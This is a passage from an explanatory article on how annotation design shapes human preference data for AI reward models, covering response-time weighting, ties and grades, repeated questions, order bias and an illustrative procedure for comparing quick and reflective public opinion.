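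Both methods can fail when people with different preferences each click once. In the college-admissions chatbot example, suppose 80% of users mildly oppose mentioning the Pell Grant (v = −0.3) and 20% strongly favour it (v = 3). The average preference is 0.2 × 3 − 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.36, in favour of mentioning it. With a threshold of 1, only 48% of clicks are in favour, so the simple ratio is −0.04, which has the wrong sign. But the response times offer a clue, because clicks in favour take 0.71 seconds on average and clicks against take 0.97.

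Echenique and colleagues use this clue by giving each click a weight that depends on its speed:

estimated average preference = (1/n) × Σ zᵢ × w(tᵢ)

Here n is the number of clicks, zᵢ is +1 or −1 depending on the choice, tᵢ is the response time, and w is the weight. With a threshold of 1, a click has a weight of 3.0 after a quarter of a second, 1.0 after half a second, 0.16 after one second, and almost zero after two seconds. The researchers prove that these weights give the correct average in expectation for any mix of preferences, even if each person clicks only once.

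The weights depend on the threshold, which the method also estimates from response times. Very fast clicks are rare when the threshold is high, because evidence needs time to build up. For a large number λ, the estimate is:

b ≈ −ln(average of e^(−λt)) / √(2λ)

Only the fastest clicks contribute much to this average. The researchers combine the results for two values of λ to make the estimate more accurate.

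In simulations with varied preferences, the standard method's error eventually stopped falling as clicks were added, even though the researchers gave it the true threshold, while the response-time method's error kept shrinking. The researchers also used 13,793 real choices that 98 people made between a smaller payment today and a larger one up to a year later. They estimated each person's preferences separately, averaged the estimates, and tested whether each method could recover that average from pooled, anonymous choices. With 5,000 choices, the response-time method's estimate was about 4 degrees from the right direction, compared with 6 or 7 degrees for clicks alone. Clicks alone were already close, though, and choosing between two payments requires far less reading than comparing two chatbot answers.

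### How skimming and slow reading mislead the method

The method allows people to have different preferences but assumes they all share one threshold. Suppose a patient annotator has a threshold of 1 and a hurried one has a threshold of 0.5, and both have a true preference of 1. The table shows the average preference the method would attribute to each of them:

| Threshold used in the calculation | Patient annotator | Hurried annotator |
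|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 3.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.0 |

Either way, the hurried annotator has much more influence than the patient one. Echenique and colleagues show that in a mixed group, the basic estimate tends towards the lowest threshold as data accumulate. This leads to the second row, where the hurried annotator has about eight times as much influence.

The consequences are worse if skimmers also make different choices from careful readers. Suppose one annotator skims two long answers for 40 seconds and picks the polished one. Another reads them for two minutes, finds a false sentence in the polished one and picks the plain one. The method would treat the first annotator as having a strong preference and the second as nearly indifferent. It would therefore give the most weight to choices by the annotators most likely to have missed the error.

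Differences in reading speed cause a similar problem. Two answers totalling 480 words take two minutes to read at 240 words a minute and three minutes at 160. If both readers decide immediately after finishing, the method counts the extra minute as indecision, so it could give less weight to the judgments of people reading in a second language. Echenique and colleagues show how to estimate and subtract a delay that is the same for everyone, but leave varying delays to future work. They also suggest including the length of the answers in the model, which could help with long texts but not with slow readers. Estimating separate thresholds for known groups, such as users of different interfaces, would help only if people within each group were similarly cautious.

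*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) tests a method that uses response times to train a reward model. The method ranks each worker's comparisons from fastest to slowest, which avoids comparing fast workers with slow ones, and trains the model to give faster choices larger score gaps. In simulations, it matched standard training with 61% to 83% of the data, but it performed poorly with real response times from 227 crowd workers who compared chatbot answers. The workers also had to grade and justify their choices, so the recorded times may have covered much more than the decision.

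Agreement between annotators was a better guide to strength of preference than response times were. When Kaufmann and colleagues ranked comparisons by how many of four annotators agreed, the reward model improved by 3.0 percentage points on a separate benchmark. But measuring agreement takes several people per comparison, while response times can be recorded with only one.

For now, developers should record response times but not use them to weight votes about long answers. The times can still identify votes cast too quickly for anyone to have read the text. Even a perfect weighting method would measure only how strongly someone preferred an answer at that moment, and they might change their mind after checking a fact.

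### Other remedies

Some other changes to the task have improved reward models, while the evidence for the rest concerns only the answers people give.

| Change | What it does to the answers | Evidence from trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Grades and ties | Records weak preferences and indifference | More accurate reward models, though some tests used simulated answers |
| Repeated questions | Identifies people who answer at random | None shown; dropping workers who often disagreed with others didn't help in the summary project |
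| Random order and wording | Balances the effect of position and exposes the effect of wording | Clearer questions sometimes helped in a driving game |
| Written reasons | Exposes misreadings and missing options | None shown |
| A second answer after a delay | Lets people use what they have since learned | None shown |
| Fact-checking tools | Helps people find errors they would miss | None shown for the tools themselves |
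| Saying how answers will be used | Can give people a reason to be truthful | None shown |

The score gap depends on how developers handle ties. Suppose 40% of annotators prefer A, 20% prefer B and 40% call them equal. If the developer drops the ties, A wins two thirds of the remaining votes and the gap is 0.69. If the developer instead counts each tie as half a vote for each answer, A's share is 60% and the gap is 0.41. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) treat ties as half votes in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*. They found that reward models learned better from finer grades, and that including some ties helped even when the number of training examples stayed the same.

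One of their grading schemes used the exact probability that people would prefer an answer, which no annotator could know, so at least some of the labels must have been simulated. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) argues that leaving out a tie option distorts the strength of preference a reward model learns, but its ties were also simulated because earlier datasets had none.

Grades such as "slightly better" and "significantly better" need numbers before a reward model can use them, and developers have often picked these by hand. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, let the model learn from the data how large a score gap each grade represents. Their method matched or beat earlier ones and predicted annotators' grades to within one level about 85% of the time. With Kaufmann and colleagues' crowd workers, however, using their stated strength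 of preference improved the benchmark score by only 0.6 points, which could easily be chance. The case for grades is promising but weaker than the simulations suggest.

Afsharrad and colleagues use the same label for "about equal" and "unsure". Developers should offer these as separate options, because someone who finds two answers equally good has expressed a view, unlike someone who can't tell. Developers can count "about equal" as a tie. They should leave "unsure" responses out of training but report how often people choose that option.

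Liu and colleagues suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of the population would prefer that answer. This gives the grade a clear meaning, but annotators then have to predict other people's views, as in some of the matching games, instead of giving their own.

Repeating questions adds little cost, but a few repeats can't reliably identify a bad annotator. Suppose a developer repeats ten comparisons and keeps only people who give the same answer at least eight times. Someone who clicks at random has about a 5% chance of passing. But someone who repeats their answer 80% of the time, as a conscientious person might on difficult pairs, has about a 32% chance of failing. Repeats are safer for measuring how reliable a set of answers is than for dismissing individuals.

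In the ChatGPT memory study, 75 of the 1,047 judgments (about 7%) were repeats. The researchers then kept only strong preferences, and their reward model predicted 72.8% of these correctly, compared with 59.6% for an AI judge (*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*). The study didn't compare this model with one trained on all the preferences, so it isn't evidence that filtering helped. Replacing human labels with cheaper AI ones carries a risk, because the AI judges chose personalised replies much more often than users did, and buying more AI labels wouldn't correct that.

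Randomising the order of answers costs almost nothing, and it may matter more for AI annotators than for people. In *Cheems* (2025), which describes how to build Chinese reward models, GPT-4o tended to prefer whichever answer came later, but human annotators showed no significant preference for either position. Both GPT-4o and the human annotators favoured longer answers when the difference in length was moderate. Randomising the order would not remove that bias, because it doesn't change the length of the answers. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend building random order and varied wording into preference datasets from the start.

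Written reasons can show that someone misread an answer or wanted an option that wasn't available. In OpenAI's consultation, they also revealed a preference that the automated method had missed. But people can be wrong about their reasons, as the stocking shoppers were, so developers should use reasons to improve the question and be cautious about using them to decide whose vote counts.

A second answer is most useful when people have learned something since their first. In the browser study, participants rated 71 of 182 recorded conversations a second time (Gebreegziabher and colleagues). The eight participants earned between $40 and $100 each, or roughly $5 to $11 per pair of ratings, although the pay also covered daily surveys. The follow-up screen showed the original conversation to help people remember it. The repeated questions may have changed some opinions, since they made one participant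 more aware of how readily chatbots agree with users. The researchers didn't train a model on the revised ratings.

Fact-checking tools should help most where annotators who answer quickly make the same mistake. But checking takes time and can fail. In Wen and colleagues' study, for example, faulty programs passed the tests that evaluators ran. Tools therefore need to check things that annotators wouldn't have thought to check themselves.

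Telling people how their answers will be used is much cheaper, and the binding-vote experiment by Carson, Groves and List suggests it can change what they say. Huang and colleagues told all their participants how their answers would be used, so their study can't show whether doing so improved the answers or the model.

### A procedure for one contested question

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how much of a common painkiller is dangerous. The answer could help a worried parent or harm someone who is suicidal. A developer wants to know whether, after some thought, the public would want the chatbot to give the amount or to decline and offer a poison helpline. The figures below are invented.

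1. **Prepare the question.** Ask about 30 people to answer in their own words, to find out which options are missing. Before collecting any votes, write down what to do if quick and slow answers disagree.
2. **Collect a broad quick sample.** Ask 1,000 people, chosen to represent the public, for a half-minute answer. Vary the wording and the order of the options at random, and include separate options for "both are acceptable" and "I can't say". Suppose 62% want the chatbot to give the amount.
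3. **Question a smaller group more slowly.** A week later, invite back a random selection of these people and continue until 400 have returned. Assign 200 of them at random to spend five minutes on the question. They read a short briefing with the best case for each side, check any facts they doubt, and give a reason with their answer. The other 200 just answer the quick question again.
4. **Compare the changes.** In the slow group, 40 people stop supporting the answer that gives the amount and 10 start supporting it, so support falls by 15 points. In the repeat group, 17 stop and 15 start, a fall of 1 point. The extra time and information therefore lowered support by about 14 points, give or take 9.
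5. **Correct the broad sample.** Subtracting 14 points from 62% gives 48%. The clear majority in the quick sample has disappeared.

Without the repeat group, the developer couldn't distinguish reflection from ordinary wavering, since 16 percent of that group changed their answers with no new information. The real effect of thinking could be larger than 14 points, because some people stick to their first answer to seem consistent. To test for this, the developer could ask the slow question to people who haven't answered the quick one.

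The main samples take 1,600 minutes, or about 27 hours. Wages would be about $370 at $14 an hour, the rate paid in the ChatGPT memory study. Preparing a fair briefing would probably cost more.

What the developer does next should depend on why the answers differ:

- If the quick and slow answers had agreed closely enough to leave the same option clearly ahead, the developer could use quick answers for similar questions and recheck a small sample from time to time.
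- If people changed their minds because of one fact, such as how easily a distressed user could act on the answer, the developer should add that fact to the quick question and ask a new sample. If the new quick answers match the slow ones, half a minute is enough after all.
- If the briefing may have swayed people, the developer should ask critics to write another and assign the two at random. If people's answers depend on which briefing they read, neither result is a sound basis for a rule.
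- If people understand the facts and still divide over values, more ratings won't settle the matter. The developer should take it to a deliberative forum or make the decision openly and publish the reasons.

Until then, the chatbot needs a temporary rule, and the developer should choose the one whose mistakes are easier to undo. Here that probably means declining to answer and offering the helpline, because a worried parent can still call for an answer, while an overdose may be irreversible.
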